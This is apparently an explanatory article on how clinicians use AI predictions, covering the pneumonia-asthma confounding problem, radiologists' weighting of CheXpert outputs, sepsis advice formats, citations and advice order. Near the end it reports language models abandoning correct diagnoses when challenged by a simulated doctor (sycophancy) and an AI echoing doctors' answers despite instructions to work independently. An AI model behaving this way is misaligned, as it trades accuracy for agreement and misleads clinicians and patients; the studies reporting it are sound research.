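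The group also changed the curve for age. Predicted risk fell sharply past age 100, to about the level of people 30 years younger. The physicians did not want to deny care to very old patients on so little evidence, so the group raised the predicted risk to match that of slightly younger people. In a sample of 5,000 patients, the change affected 28 and made the model classify two more survivors as likely deaths. We can't tell from that small loss of accuracy whether the edit was wise, because the sample has the same treatment problem as the training data.

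An editor can therefore do harm that no test reveals. GAM Changer shows how each edit affects different groups, logs the reasons and lets users undo changes, but Wang and colleagues accept that these features won't stop every bad edit. Seven data scientists tried the tool on a model of loan repayment that gave lower scores to applicants with almost no debt. Five of them thought the pattern made sense, since such people may have little experience with loans. Two of those five raised the scores anyway, one to avoid punishing people for having no debt. That may be good policy, but a log of edits should distinguish it from correcting a mistake in the data.

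### Other conditions that seemed protective

When Caruana and colleagues read the whole model, they found patterns that the 1990s team had missed. A history of chest pain was associated with more than 30% lower odds of death, and chronic lung disease with 18% lower odds. They suspected that early and aggressive care was again the reason, but said someone should investigate before editing those terms in the model.

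The heart rate curve exposed a problem with how staff had recorded the data. The model could not distinguish between rates from 40 to 120, and the researchers found no patients with a recorded rate in that range. The database used zero both for normal values and for values missing from the medical record, so the model could not tell the two apart.

Lengerich and colleagues compared such patterns with treatment records from intensive care units at a Boston hospital. Creatinine is a waste product that builds up in the blood when the kidneys fail, so higher levels should mean a higher risk of death. But in the hospital's most recent data, the risk peaked at 3 to 5 milligrams per deciliter and fell at higher levels. Doctors' use of continuous dialysis rose steeply at 3 and again at 6. The risk also dipped at a very high level of blood sodium, where patients received more water and electrolytes.

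A dip like this would mislead a system that ranks patients by need, but it may also point to better treatment. If dialysis makes the sickest kidney patients safer than moderately sick ones, some moderately sick patients might benefit from starting it earlier. Lengerich and colleagues say confirming this would take studies that follow new patients.

### Telling an artifact from a discovery

Doctors noticed the asthma problem because the pattern surprised them, but surprise alone is not enough reason to reject a finding. A hospital that deleted every pattern its doctors found odd might also have discarded the unexpected signs of infection that the neonatal nurses recognized.

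Even the asthma explanation is less certain than it usually sounds. Neither the 2015 paper nor Caruana's talk reports how many asthma patients went to intensive care. The dataset included nobody treated at home, so the claim that asthma patients would be at much higher risk at home rests on medical knowledge. Asthma has also looked protective in settings where patients probably received more similar care. *Association between comorbid asthma and prognosis of critically ill patients* reports that among critically ill people with severe sepsis, those with stable asthma died at a 35% lower rate over 28 days. *Significant association between asthma and a lower risk of mortality* reports that among people hospitalized with COVID-19 in Spain, those with asthma had 27% lower odds of death. Hospitals may admit asthma patients when they are less ill, which could produce both results, but asthma itself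 might also account for part of the lower death rate in the pneumonia data.

The sepsis study also suggests caution, because patients having an asthma flare-up had about four times the odds of dying in intensive care, although the estimate is very imprecise. A single "asthma" category may combine patients at low risk with patients in great danger, and a doctor can often tell them apart by listening to their chests.

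The most useful check is to compare patients who received the same care. In the invented hospital, this would show death rates of 20% and 10% on ordinary wards. Real comparisons are harder, because doctors choose who goes to intensive care and may leave only the healthiest asthma patients on the wards. It also helps to compare hospitals with different intensive care admission practices. If asthma looks protective only where asthma patients go straight to intensive care, treatment is the likely cause.

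Analysts should also check when staff recorded each fact. The pneumonia dataset used the most abnormal findings from a patient's first 48 hours in the hospital, and treatment could already have affected them. A model meant to guide admission should use only what a doctor knows when deciding whether to admit the patient.

Sometimes the records include no untreated patients for comparison. In a 2024 interview with the North Carolina Medical Journal, Caruana gave the example of a hospital where every patient with a certain heart condition gets a daily aspirin. The hospital's data can't show what would happen to those patients without the aspirin, no matter how many patients it covers.

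Expert estimates can partly fill such a gap. *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes* (Shen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) studied 2,497 patients after cardiac arrest. For 1,429 of them, nobody could know whether they would have recovered, usually because doctors had withdrawn life support or another condition had intervened. Three to five experts reviewed each of these cases and estimated the patient's chances had treatment continued. Models that ranked patients with known outcomes about equally well gave quite different probabilities for the others, so a hospital that compared models only on known outcomes could easily choose a worse one. The experts were still guessing, and they may have shared the pessimism that led their colleagues to stop treatment.

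Until someone has made these checks, a system should not tell a doctor that an asthma patient is at low risk. It could say: "In past records, pneumonia patients with asthma died in the hospital less often than those without it. They may have received more intensive care, so this does not show that they would be safe at home."

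## Radiologists reading chest X-rays with AI predictions

Even an accurate prediction helps only if the doctor combines it properly with the other evidence. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) tested how well radiologists do this. They asked 227 professional radiologists to read chest X-rays with and without predictions from an AI that was more accurate than most of them. On average, the predictions did not make the radiologists more accurate.

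### How the experiment worked

Most of the radiologists worked for companies that read images remotely for US hospitals, and 33 worked for a hospital group in Vietnam. The X-rays came from 324 past patients of Stanford's healthcare system. The AI, CheXpert, was trained on 224,316 chest X-rays and made its predictions from the image alone.

Radiologists usually also have the patient's clinical history, which includes the treating doctor's notes, vital signs and laboratory results. The history can change what an image means. For example, a cloudy patch on a lung could be pus from pneumonia, but if the patient has no cough, it is more likely to be blood, which can be a sign of cancer.

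Each radiologist worked under four conditions: the X-ray alone, with the patient's history, with the AI's predictions, and with both. In the largest group, 159 radiologists each read 60 patients once, 15 in each condition. The radiologists in Vietnam read the same 60 patients in all four conditions, with at least two weeks between sessions so that they would forget their earlier answers. The other 35 read 50 patients without the AI and then again with it.

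For each possible problem, the radiologist set a slider between 0% and 100% to show how likely it was. The slider had six zones, labeled from "highly unlikely" to "highly likely." Radiologists also said whether the patient needed treatment or follow-up. The AI's advice was a probability for each problem. The main results cover two broad problems: cloudy patches in the lungs ("airspace opacity") and abnormalities of the heart and the middle of the chest.

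Many chest problems have no definitive test, and doctors order further tests mainly for patients they are worried about, which creates selective labels again. The researchers therefore had five experienced chest specialists read every case along with the patient's history, and counted a problem as present if the average of their probability estimates was above 50%. "Accuracy" in this experiment means agreement with that panel.

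### What the AI and the history changed

When the radiologists saw only the X-ray, their probabilities differed from the panel's verdict, counted as 0% or 100%, by about 23 percentage points on average. Seeing the clinical history reduced that gap by 4%. Seeing the AI's predictions moved their probabilities 18% closer to the AI's but had no detectable effect on the gap from the panel's verdict. The predictions also made the radiologists about 4% slower.

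Gains in some cases and losses in others cancel out in the average. Seeing the AI's prediction made radiologists more accurate when it put the chance of a problem below 20%, but less accurate when it fell in the middle of the range. The predictions also helped radiologists who had been unsure and hurt those who were already confident that nothing was wrong.

The AI scored 0.85 on AUC, the measure Caruana and colleagues used for pneumonia, and beat 78% of the radiologists. An ideal combination of the AI's prediction and the radiologist's would have scored 0.88. But the AI's rank depends heavily on whose opinion counts as the correct answer. When the researchers replaced the panel's opinion with the average opinion of other radiologists in the experiment who had the patient's history, the AI beat only 43% of the radiologists.

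The finding that the predictions did not help is better supported. The researchers scored the results in six other ways, and the largest average improvement was 0.6 percentage points. By one measure, the AI made the radiologists about 2 points worse.

The benefit of the history is less certain than it first appears, because radiologists who had it were working from the same information as the panel that judged them. When the panel's verdict was clear, the benefit was too small to detect.

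### How a radiologist should combine two readings

Agarwal and colleagues compared the radiologists with someone who combines the evidence perfectly using Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability. The formula is simplest in odds, the chance that something is true divided by the chance that it is false. A probability of 20% is odds of 0.2 ÷ 0.8, or 0.25.

The correct odds after seeing the AI's prediction are

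odds from own reading × Pr(AI's prediction | problem present, own reading) ÷ Pr(AI's prediction | problem absent, own reading).

The two probabilities after the multiplication sign form the likelihood ratio. Among patients whose X-rays the radiologist would read the same way, it compares how often the AI makes this prediction for those who have the problem with how often it does for those who don't. A ratio above 1 should raise the radiologist's estimate, and a ratio below 1 should lower it.

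To measure mistakes, the researchers allowed each part to have its own weight:

odds after seeing the AI = (odds from own reading)^*d* × (likelihood ratio)^*b*.

A perfect reader would give a weight of 1 to both their own reading and the AI's prediction. The radiologists' estimated weights were 0.88 for their own reading and 0.26 for the AI's prediction.

In an invented example, a radiologist gives an AI prediction too little weight. The radiologist first puts the chance of fluid in the lungs at 20%, or odds of 0.25. The AI then gives a high prediction. Among patients with similar X-rays, it gives such a prediction eight times as often to those with fluid as to those without. The correct odds are therefore 0.25 × 8 = 2, which is a 67% chance. If the radiologist gives the AI a weight of 0.26, they multiply the odds by 8^0.26, or about 1.7, instead of 8 and reach 30%.

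A radiologist who makes this mistake adjusts their estimate in the right direction, but not far enough. Agarwal and colleagues prove that if this is the radiologist's only error, AI predictions never make their decisions worse on average. This mistake therefore can't explain why the radiologists did worse when the AI was uncertain.

**Counting the same evidence twice.** In a second invented example, 20% of all patients have fluid in their lungs. The radiologist notices a faint shadow and puts the chance of fluid at 40%, or odds of 0.67. The AI predicts 50%. That looks like strong evidence, because it raises the odds from the usual 0.25 to 1, a factor of 4. A radiologist who treats the prediction as independent evidence multiplies 0.67 by 4 and gets odds of 2.67, or 73%.

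But the AI's prediction comes from the same faint shadow the radiologist saw. Suppose that among patients with such a shadow, the AI predicts 50% equally often for those with and without fluid. The likelihood ratio is then 1, and the radiologist should stay at 40%. If the AI usually predicts 70% when a shadow like this is really fluid, a prediction of 50% is evidence against fluid, and the radiologist should have lowered the estimate instead of raising it.

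The radiologists' answers fit this pattern. When the AI's prediction was between 20% and 60%, they raised their estimates on average, although a perfect reader would have lowered them. The researchers also sorted the readings by how treating the AI as independent would change a radiologist's estimate. In 23% of readings, the estimate would move in the wrong direction, and the AI's predictions widened the average gap from the panel by 4.2 percentage points. In 25%, it would move in the right direction without overshooting, and the gap narrowed by 9.5 points. In the rest, where it could overshoot, the gap widened by 3.2 points.

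The two errors partly offset each other. In the second example, a radiologist who gave the AI a weight of 0.26 would end up at 49% instead of 73%. Persuading radiologists to trust the AI more could therefore backfire if they kept counting the same evidence twice.

The evidence for double counting is stronger than the evidence for underweighting. A model with double counting fit the radiologists' answers much better than models without it, although the researchers had not preregistered this comparison. In one check, they first adjusted the radiologists' unaided probabilities to match how often the panel found a problem. The double-counting model still fit best, but the two weights were almost equal, at 0.60 for the AI and 0.64 for the radiologist's own reading. Some of the apparent underweighting may therefore come from how radiologists use a probability slider.

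Radiologists lowered their estimates when the AI was confident that a problem was absent. That doesn't fit another explanation the researchers considered, that fear of lawsuits made radiologists raise their estimates but never lower them.

### Giving each case to the AI or the radiologist

Agarwal and colleagues then asked who should read each X-ray. A hospital could use the AI's prediction to send the case to the AI alone, a radiologist alone, or a radiologist who sees the prediction. They chose the option with the lowest total of

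(cost of a missed problem × expected errors) + cost of the radiologist's time.

The researchers valued radiologists' time at $10 per patient. They used the radiologists' own follow-up decisions to estimate how heavily they weighed a false alarm relative to a miss. The typical radiologist gave a false alarm about half the weight of a miss.

When the AI was confident that a problem was absent, it did better alone than a radiologist who had seen its prediction. Seeing the prediction also didn't save the radiologist any time. When the AI was uncertain, radiologists did better without its prediction. There were therefore few cases in which it made sense to have a radiologist read with the AI's help.

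For cloudy patches in the lungs, the AI would decide almost every case if a missed problem cost less than $100. If a miss were very costly, radiologists would read about half the cases, mostly without seeing the AI's prediction. Compared with radiologists reading every case unaided, the most accurate division of cases would reduce errors and save $4.90 of radiologist time per patient.

If radiologists combined the AI's predictions with their own readings perfectly, they would read many more cases with the AI's help. Even if a miss cost $10,000, though, the AI would still handle 21% of cases alone, because the radiologist's reading wouldn't change the decision.

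Having either the radiologist or the AI read each case, but not both, avoids most disagreements between them. This suits chest X-rays because both use the same image. In the model by Amin and colleagues, a person who counts shared evidence twice still benefits from AI advice if the person and the AI have mostly different information. With moderate overlap, a weak AI does harm and only a strong one helps. With heavy overlap, letting one of them decide alone is always better. It might therefore be worth showing radiologists the predictions of an AI that drew on records they hadn't seen.

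*Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2025) found a slightly different answer for fact-checking. The best policy was to let the AI decide the cases it was confident about and have people decide the rest after seeing its prediction. Showing the prediction added almost nothing to the benefit of dividing the cases. People also put in less effort when the AI seemed confident, which is another reason not to ask them to double-check those cases.

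### What dividing the cases assumes

A hospital that lets the AI decide alone needs evidence that the AI is right when it is confident. The experiment's only evidence on this is the panel's opinion, and its patients all came from one healthcare system. *A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration* (2024) warns that a very confident prediction is not enough to make a case obvious. Its main result is that no fixed rule for combining two predictors is reliable in every setting unless the rule essentially relies on one of them. A hospital therefore needs its own data on when its radiologists and its AI are wrong, and whether they make the same mistakes.

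The calculation also considers only one problem at a time. An AI may be confident that a patient has no cloudy patches but unsure about a broken rib. If a radiologist has to look at the X-ray anyway, the hospital saves little time by relying on the AI for cloudy patches, and the radiologist may notice one that the AI missed.

Dividing the cases could also change how radiologists work. A radiologist who knows the AI has already removed the easy cases may expect more disease in the rest. The experiment measured how radiologists read an ordinary mix of patients, so it can't show how they would adapt.

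As training, the radiologists had seen 50 example X-rays with the AI's predictions, and figures on its accuracy. Before they could start, they also had to answer correctly that the AI did not use the clinical history. A note saying "this prediction uses only the X-ray" is therefore unlikely to stop double counting by itself. Longer training or regular feedback might work better, but Agarwal and colleagues did not test either.

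Software could also combine the radiologist's judgment with the AI's. The radiologist would enter a probability before seeing the AI's, and the software would use past cases to calculate a combined probability. This would keep the radiologist's private information without anyone having to estimate a likelihood ratio. The researchers left this option for later work because radiologists might exaggerate their answers to get the result they wanted.

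Accountability is a harder problem, because the hospital must decide who is responsible if the AI reads an X-ray alone and misses a tumor. The radiologists in the experiment were reading old cases, so they could not harm a patient or face a lawsuit. Rajpurkar, one of the researchers, has since argued for separate roles for radiologists and AI. In RSNA's *Researchers Advocate for Separate Roles Between AI and Humans*, he suggests independent certification bodies with clinical and technical expertise. Radiology Business' *Noted scientists urge imaging groups to consider ‘division of labor’* describes Rajpurkar and cardiologist Eric Topol's version of the proposal, in which radiologists and AI would still read some cases together.

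CheXpert is also an old system that reads only images. Agarwal and colleagues leave open whether their results apply to generative AI, such as the language models that some physicians now consult.

### Years of use in a real hospital

The experiment was fairly realistic for a laboratory study. The radiologists agreed with the panel about as often as the Stanford radiologists who originally read the X-rays, and offering some of them a bonus for accuracy made no clear difference. But the experiment lasted only a few sessions, so it can't show how radiologists behave after years of using the same AI.

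*Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis, 2026) followed 389 radiologists at a large US health system that introduced an AI for finding blood clots in the lungs. The data covered 117,063 scans. When the AI detected a clot, it moved the scan to the top of the radiologist's queue and showed an orange alert with the suspicious area highlighted.

In the first year, radiologists rejected 30% of the clots that the AI reported. By the second year they rejected 12%, and the rate then leveled off. They may have learned that the AI was usually right (appropriate reliance), or they may have stopped checking it carefully (automation bias). The study can't yet distinguish between the two, because it mostly measures agreement and has no independent verdict on each scan. Patient death rates stayed roughly the same, which is mildly reassuring, but a few missed clots would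 be hard to see in those figures.

Even after years of use, some radiologists rejected half of the clots the AI reported, while others accepted nearly all. Those who opened a preview of the AI's alerts about a quarter of the time agreed with it most, in 91% of cases where it reported a clot. Agreement was 81% both among those who rarely opened the preview and among those who opened it often. Those who rarely opened it may have been ignoring the AI, and those who opened it often may have been checking it closely, so a hospital can't tell from an override rate alone whether its radiologists are paying proper attention to the AI's findings.

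### Advice with a human or AI label

An earlier experiment, *Do as AI say* (Gaube, Suresh and colleagues, 2021), tested whether doctors treat advice differently when they think it comes from an AI. In it, 138 radiologists and 127 doctors in internal or emergency medicine saw eight chest X-rays, each with a short patient history and a suggested diagnosis. Human experts had prepared all the advice, but half of the participants read that it came from an AI and the rest that it came from an experienced radiologist. For each doctor, the advice was right in six cases and wrong in two.

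The radiologists rated the same advice as worse when it was labeled as coming from AI, while the other doctors' ratings showed no clear difference. But the label had no detectable effect on either group's diagnoses, so here too, attitudes to AI predicted behavior poorly.

Both groups did much worse with wrong advice, however it was labeled. Radiologists performed about 40% better when the advice was right, and the other doctors about 38% better. Every case came with advice, so the experiment doesn't show how the doctors would have done alone. Some of the gap may come from good advice helping rather than bad advice hurting.

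Gaube and colleagues gave doctors a diagnosis before they had made their own, which may have led them to look for signs that confirmed it. This may explain why the results seem to conflict with the finding that radiologists give AI too little weight. Doctors who consult a colleague usually examine the case first. Gaube and colleagues suggest that showing AI advice only on request might reduce the tendency to look for confirming signs, though they did not test this. The doctors were also less confident when their diagnosis was wrong, so a clear display of the system's uncertainty might have prompted some of them to look again.

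About 28% of the radiologists got the diagnosis wrong both times the advice was wrong, and another 28% got it right both times. Two cases are too few to show lasting differences between people, since a radiologist could have had two hard X-rays by chance.

### Which radiologists benefit

*Heterogeneity and predictors of the effects of AI assistance on radiologists* (Yu, Moehring and colleagues, 2024) looked for traits that hospitals could use to predict which radiologists would benefit from AI. It studied 140 of the radiologists in the experiment by Agarwal and colleagues. Across 15 chest problems, the AI's effect ranged from making a radiologist's probabilities 1.4 percentage points more accurate to 1.3 points less accurate. Years of experience, specializing in chest images and previous use of AI tools did not predict who benefited. The AI's errors mattered more, because inaccurate predictions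 made radiologists perform worse.

Less accurate radiologists did not reliably benefit more from the AI. It is easy to find such a link by mistake, because a radiologist who does unusually badly without the AI will probably do better next time with or without it, which makes the AI appear to have helped. Yu and colleagues found a strong link between lower skill and greater improvement when they measured both on the same patients, but it was no longer statistically significant when they used different patients for each.

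Martin (2026), in *Revisiting the ABCs of Working with AI*, found a clearer pattern after accounting for radiologists' confidence. Martin compared the average confidence of all 227 radiologists with how often each was right. Among equally accurate radiologists, those whose confidence was closer to their accuracy gained more from the AI. Among those whose confidence matched their accuracy equally well, the less accurate gained more. This makes sense because radiologists who make many mistakes have more to gain from advice, but they need to know when they are likely to be wrong.

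The effects were small. The AI raised average accuracy from 90.1% to 90.6%, and a typical difference in how realistically radiologists judged their own accuracy was associated with a further gain of about half a percentage point. Martin measured accuracy across 15 problems only by whether each probability fell on the right side of 50%, so it could improve slightly even though Agarwal and colleagues found no improvement in the probabilities themselves. The pattern was not statistically significant in a smaller group of 140 radiologists, and a more detailed measure of calibration showed no clear link with benefit.

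Martin's results don't establish that correcting a radiologist's confidence would make the AI more useful. A hospital could find out by showing radiologists how their confidence compared with their accuracy on old cases, then testing them on new cases with and without the AI.

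## The form of AI advice to physicians

In the chest X-ray experiment, the AI always gave its advice as a probability for each problem. A system could instead recommend one treatment, list several, or only warn against the worst. It could also cite sources, and it could show its advice before or after doctors make up their own minds. Recent experiments have varied these features, and the forms that sound safest did not always work best.

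### One recommendation or several options

In *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions*, Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues (2026) compared three forms of AI advice on treating sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Sepsis can deprive the organs of blood. Doctors respond with intravenous fluids, vasopressors (drugs that tighten the blood vessels and raise blood pressure), or both. Some patients already have too much fluid and need diuretics to remove it.

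The AI in the study finds the 100 past patients most like the current one and groups them by the treatment they received. It then recommends the treatment whose group had the lowest death rate. Each of the 12 possible treatments combines one of four fluid options with one of three vasopressor options.

This method could make the same kind of mistake as the pneumonia models. One sample screen recommends stopping fluids and weaning the patient off all vasopressors. Doctors tend to do that when a patient is recovering, so the plan may look safe because the patients who received it were already getting better. Matching patients on how ill they are reduces this problem but may not remove it.

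The researchers first checked the AI against the records of 6,928 patients, using a common method that gives extra weight to patients whose doctors happened to do what the AI would have recommended. By this estimate, the AI's plans were better overall than the doctors' own. The advantage disappeared in some kinds of complex cases, such as patients with abnormal results in several organ systems. Doctors are most likely to want help with complex cases, so the researchers used six such cases for the experiment.

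The participants were 228 American critical care physicians, 92% of whom had worked in intensive care for at least five years. Each treated four to six of the patients on paper, choosing among 14 to 16 plans for each patient. For comparison, every physician decided one randomly chosen case without advice. For the other cases, one group saw a single recommended treatment, a second saw two or three options to consider, and a third saw one to three options to avoid.

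Five sepsis experts had already scored every plan from 1 to 7. A choice counted as optimal if no other plan for that patient had a higher score.

| Advice | Optimal choices | Optimal choices if physicians had always followed the advice |
|---|---|---|
| None | 47.1% | – |
| One recommended treatment | 56.3% | 31.8% |
| Options to consider | 47.9% | 31.2% |
| Options to avoid | 42.9% | 43.2% |

None of the three forms of advice led to significantly better or worse decisions than no advice. The single recommendation came closest to a significant difference, but its 9-point advantage over no advice could be due to chance. It did significantly better than advice on which options to avoid, though only narrowly in the preregistered analysis, which used the full range of scores.

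The experts' scores are an imperfect standard, because the experts initially disagreed widely about 28 of the 88 plans and had to settle those scores by discussion. Unaided physicians also disagreed, together choosing an average of almost eight different plans per patient.

The gap between the two columns for the single recommendation is more surprising. Always following this poor advice would have produced optimal choices in fewer than a third of cases, yet the physicians who saw it did at least as well as those who saw no advice.

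### How physicians improved on poor advice

Physicians who received the recommendation chose exactly that plan 26.8% of the time, compared with 8.0% for unaided physicians. The increase was about as large for poor recommendations as for good ones, so some physicians probably relied on the AI too much.

Others changed part of the plan. Sivaraman and colleagues placed the plans on a grid, with fluid choices along one side and vasopressor choices along the other. They called a plan adjacent if it matched the AI's plan on one treatment and was one step away on the other. For example, if the AI recommended up to a liter of fluid and no vasopressor, the same fluid with one vasopressor would be adjacent.

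When the AI's recommendation was poor, physicians chose plans adjacent to it 38.8% of the time, compared with 25.5% for unaided physicians. When it was good, they chose adjacent plans less often than unaided physicians did. When the recommendation was poor, adjacent plans were also much more likely to be optimal than plans further from it. Physicians often kept the AI's choice about fluid but changed its choice about vasopressors.

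The AI could not have recommended some of the adjacent plans because its 12 plans included no conditional ones, such as giving a little fluid and starting a vasopressor only if the patient does not respond. For one patient, seeing the AI's recommendation made physicians 24 percentage points more likely to choose a conditional plan.

The researchers think the disagreement led physicians to look at the case again. Seven participants wrote that the AI had made them think harder, and five of them had seen a single recommendation. One felt "like someone else was watching over me judging my decision." These comments are weak evidence of what the other physicians were thinking. The researchers also added the analysis of adjacent plans after collecting the data, and it covers only six patients.

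Adapting the advice could work only because the AI's plan was often close to a good one. If the AI had recommended removing fluid from a patient who badly needed more, a plan one step away from that recommendation might still have been harmful.

### Why softer advice did not protect physicians

In this experiment, physicians who saw options to consider chose one of the listed plans 38.5% of the time, compared with 15.6% for unaided physicians, whether the list was good or poor. They did not move toward adjacent plans as the other group had. Earlier research had suggested that less prescriptive advice would make doctors think for themselves, but these physicians seem to have used it as a list to choose from.

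A list can also be confusing. The options sometimes conflicted, and one physician wrote, "It is frustrating to get opposing recommendations with similar confidence." Working out why the AI had listed conflicting plans may have distracted physicians from the patient.

The AI's warnings about which plans to avoid had little effect because physicians rarely chose those plans anyway. The warnings had the most effect when the AI wrongly warned against a good plan, which reduced the share of physicians choosing it from 15.5% to 4.1%. Twenty-three participants commented that they would rather know what to do than what not to do.

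A hospital therefore should not assume that vague advice is safer than a clear recommendation. Sivaraman and colleagues suggest showing the recommendation first and letting doctors open the alternatives, though they have not tested this. The result may also depend on experience, since these physicians knew enough to correct a poor plan, whereas the novice IT workers described earlier often could not tell whether a suggestion was right.

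### Two measures of reliance

The sepsis physicians saw the advice before choosing, so the experiment can't show which of them changed their minds. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026), doctors answered first. The 46 participants worked in dermatology in 21 countries, and each answered 16 multiple-choice questions about skin disease. After each answer, the doctor saw what an AI called CORA had chosen.

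CORA is a language model that searches guidelines, textbooks and case reports, then answers with citations. The doctors rated whether each cited source supported CORA's answer, and were told to judge this separately from whether they thought the answer was right. They could then keep or change their own answer.

Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. The doctors changed 110 wrong answers to right ones and 23 right answers to wrong ones.

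An average like this combines two kinds of behavior, so Chanda and colleagues measured them separately. Both measures cover only cases where the choice between the doctor's answer and the AI's made a difference:

relative AI reliance = cases where the doctor switched to the AI's right answer ÷ all cases where the doctor was first wrong and the AI was right

relative self-reliance = cases where the doctor kept a right answer ÷ all cases where the doctor was first right and the AI was wrong

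A doctor who always follows the AI scores 100% on the first measure and 0% on the second, while one who never follows it scores the reverse. Appropriate reliance means scoring high on both. The doctors in this study scored 64.3% and 64.6%, so they were not following the AI blindly, but they made the wrong choice in about a third of each kind of case.

### Citations that seem to support the answer

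The scores changed sharply with what the doctors thought of the citations.

| | At least one source seemed to support the AI | No source seemed to support the AI |
|---|---|---|
| Switched to the AI's right answer | 93 of 121 (76.9%) | 17 of 50 (34.0%) |
| Kept a right answer when the AI was wrong | 8 of 23 (34.8%) | 23 of 25 (92.0%) |

When a citation seemed to support a wrong answer, doctors gave up their own right answer in 15 of 23 cases and kept it in the other 8 (34.8%). The bottom row covers only 48 decisions, so its percentages are rough. The true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 17% to 53%, rather than 34.8%. Even so, the gap between 34.8% and 92.0% is unlikely to be due to chance.

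The doctors had good reason to pay attention to the citations. CORA was right 92.9% of the time on questions where most raters saw support, and 65.8% of the time on the others. The table also shows that the doctors could have used the AI more. Where a source seemed supportive and either the doctor or the AI was right, the AI was right in 121 of 144 cases and the doctors ended up right in 101. Where no source seemed supportive, the AI was right in 50 of 75 cases and the doctors ended up right in 40. Their suspicion of unsupported answers led to more mistakes than it prevented.

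That calculation gives every question equal weight, but in a clinic, giving up a correct diagnosis of skin cancer could do far more harm than failing to correct a mistake about a mild rash.

The study also does not establish that citations caused the doctors to switch. Doctors who already leaned toward the AI's answer may have judged its sources more favorably, despite the instructions. To test whether citations change doctors' minds, researchers would have to show some doctors an answer with citations and others the same answer without them.

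An accurate source can still give false support. Suppose an AI diagnoses rosacea in a patient with a red face and cites a textbook chapter on how rosacea reddens the cheeks. The chapter is correct, but lupus can redden the cheeks too. If the doctor suspects lupus, a useful source would explain how to tell the two conditions apart. When an AI's finding contradicts the doctor's, the AI should cite evidence on the point of disagreement instead of general evidence for its own answer.

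*Agentic AI Enhances Physician Trust in Clinical Decision Making* (Yan, Fang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of a citation that meets this standard. A young woman with poorly controlled asthma had a racing heartbeat. The AI first chose adenosine, the usual treatment, then found a guideline indicating that adenosine is dangerous for people with asthma and changed its answer to verapamil. A doctor who had planned to give adenosine could check that source quickly and see why it mattered for this patient.

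In 84.1% of 315 cases, the three physicians in that study preferred the reasoning of an AI that could search and use other tools, without knowing which version they were reading. Seeing the AI's research increased their trust in it, but they still ranked some of its wrong answers as the ones they would most willingly adopt.

### Advice before or after the doctor's own judgment

People's estimates tend to stay close to the first figure or opinion they encounter, an effect psychologists call anchoring. This suggests that doctors should decide before seeing the AI's advice. *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2026) tested this idea with 70 American doctors and a version of GPT-4 set up for diagnosis.

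The doctors had an hour to work through up to six written cases. One group saw the AI's diagnoses and suggested next steps before giving their own. The other group answered first, then saw the AI's answers and had to keep or revise their own. In both groups, the AI could produce a table showing where it and the doctor agreed and disagreed, with a short critique of each diagnosis.

Doctors scored 75% with ordinary reference tools, 85% when the AI's advice came first, and 82% when it came second. The 3-point difference between the two orders could easily be due to chance, since the researchers designed the trial to detect a difference of 10 points. Putting the AI's advice first had a clearer advantage, 8.9 points, for the final diagnosis and next steps, which are the decisions that matter most to a patient.

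The trial doesn't support a general rule that doctors should commit to an opinion before seeing advice. But the AI scored 87% alone, well above the unaided doctors, and staying close to a good adviser's opinion usually helps. With a weaker AI, it might be better for doctors to give their own opinion first. In the X-ray experiment by Gaube and colleagues, doctors who saw a wrong diagnosis before making their own did badly.

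Advice given after doctors have formed a plan can still change their decisions if they have to respond to it. When doctors in the study by Everett and colleagues answered before seeing the AI's advice, they then had to decide explicitly whether to keep or revise their answer. The score for diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases and fell in 12. Doctors in the MARS-ED trial also saw a prediction after forming a plan, but they almost never changed their treatment. Although the cases and the advice were very different, the explicit decision that Everett and colleagues required is one likely reason for the different results.

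The order also affected the AI. In a sample of 58 cases from the two groups, the AI's list contained all three of the doctor's diagnoses in only 3% of cases when the AI went first, but in 48% when it had already seen the doctor's answers, even though its instructions were to analyze the case independently. A doctor who sees such a list may take it as confirmation when it partly repeats the doctor's own answers, which is another way to count the same evidence twice.

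A hospital can avoid this without deciding who should go first. The AI can analyze the case before it sees the doctor's opinion, and the software can hold back the result until the doctor has recorded that opinion.

### Time pressure

*Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026) studied how much weight experts give an AI when they are in a hurry. 28 pathology experts estimated the percentage of tumor cells in 20 tissue images, first alone and then, at least two weeks later, with an AI's estimate on the screen. They had only ten seconds for half of the images.

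Like Logg and colleagues, Rosbach and colleagues measured how far people moved from their first estimate toward the advice. On average, people moved an estimated 41% of the way without a time limit and 48% with one. More experienced experts relied on the AI somewhat less.

A weight close to 0.5, which roughly averages the two estimates, is sensible if they are independent and equally accurate. In this study the AI was very accurate on about half the images and made large errors on many of the others. The experts gave less weight to the poor estimates but still moved toward them.

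AI advice can improve experts' average estimates and still make the resulting decisions worse. On average, the AI brought the experts closer to the true percentage of tumor cells. But one kind of DNA test needs a sample with at least 25% tumor cells, because below that it may miss a mutation and lead to the wrong treatment. The experts moved their estimates across the 25% line to agree with the AI 67 times, and 38 of those changes turned a right judgment into a wrong one.

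Those 38 changes make up about 7% of all the judgments. Some would probably have happened without the AI, because people often give different estimates when they see the same image weeks later. Nineteen occurred with the time limit and 19 without it. The errors in these cases were larger under time pressure, averaging 28 percentage points instead of 19, but with so few cases the difference could be due to chance.

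The clearest finding is that time pressure increased the weight given to the AI's advice. A hurried doctor is likely to rely on the AI more, so a hospital should not count on that doctor to catch the AI's errors. However, a countdown only crudely imitates a busy day, when the pressure comes from a long queue of patients.

### When the AI gives way to the doctor

In the cases discussed so far, the AI's finding stayed the same while the doctor decided what to do about it. But a doctor can argue with a language model, which may then drop a correct finding. Researchers call this sycophancy, a tendency to agree with users at the expense of accuracy. It could be especially harmful with experienced practitioners, who are the most likely to object with confidence.

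Lopez, Everett and colleagues (2026), in *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations*, tested 21 versions of eight models on 61 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. After a model chose a diagnosis, a simulated doctor challenged it. The researchers counted how often models that were wrong accepted a correct argument, and how often models that were right accepted an argument for a plausible wrong diagnosis. These are close to the two measures of reliance above, except that the AI, not the doctor, receives the advice.

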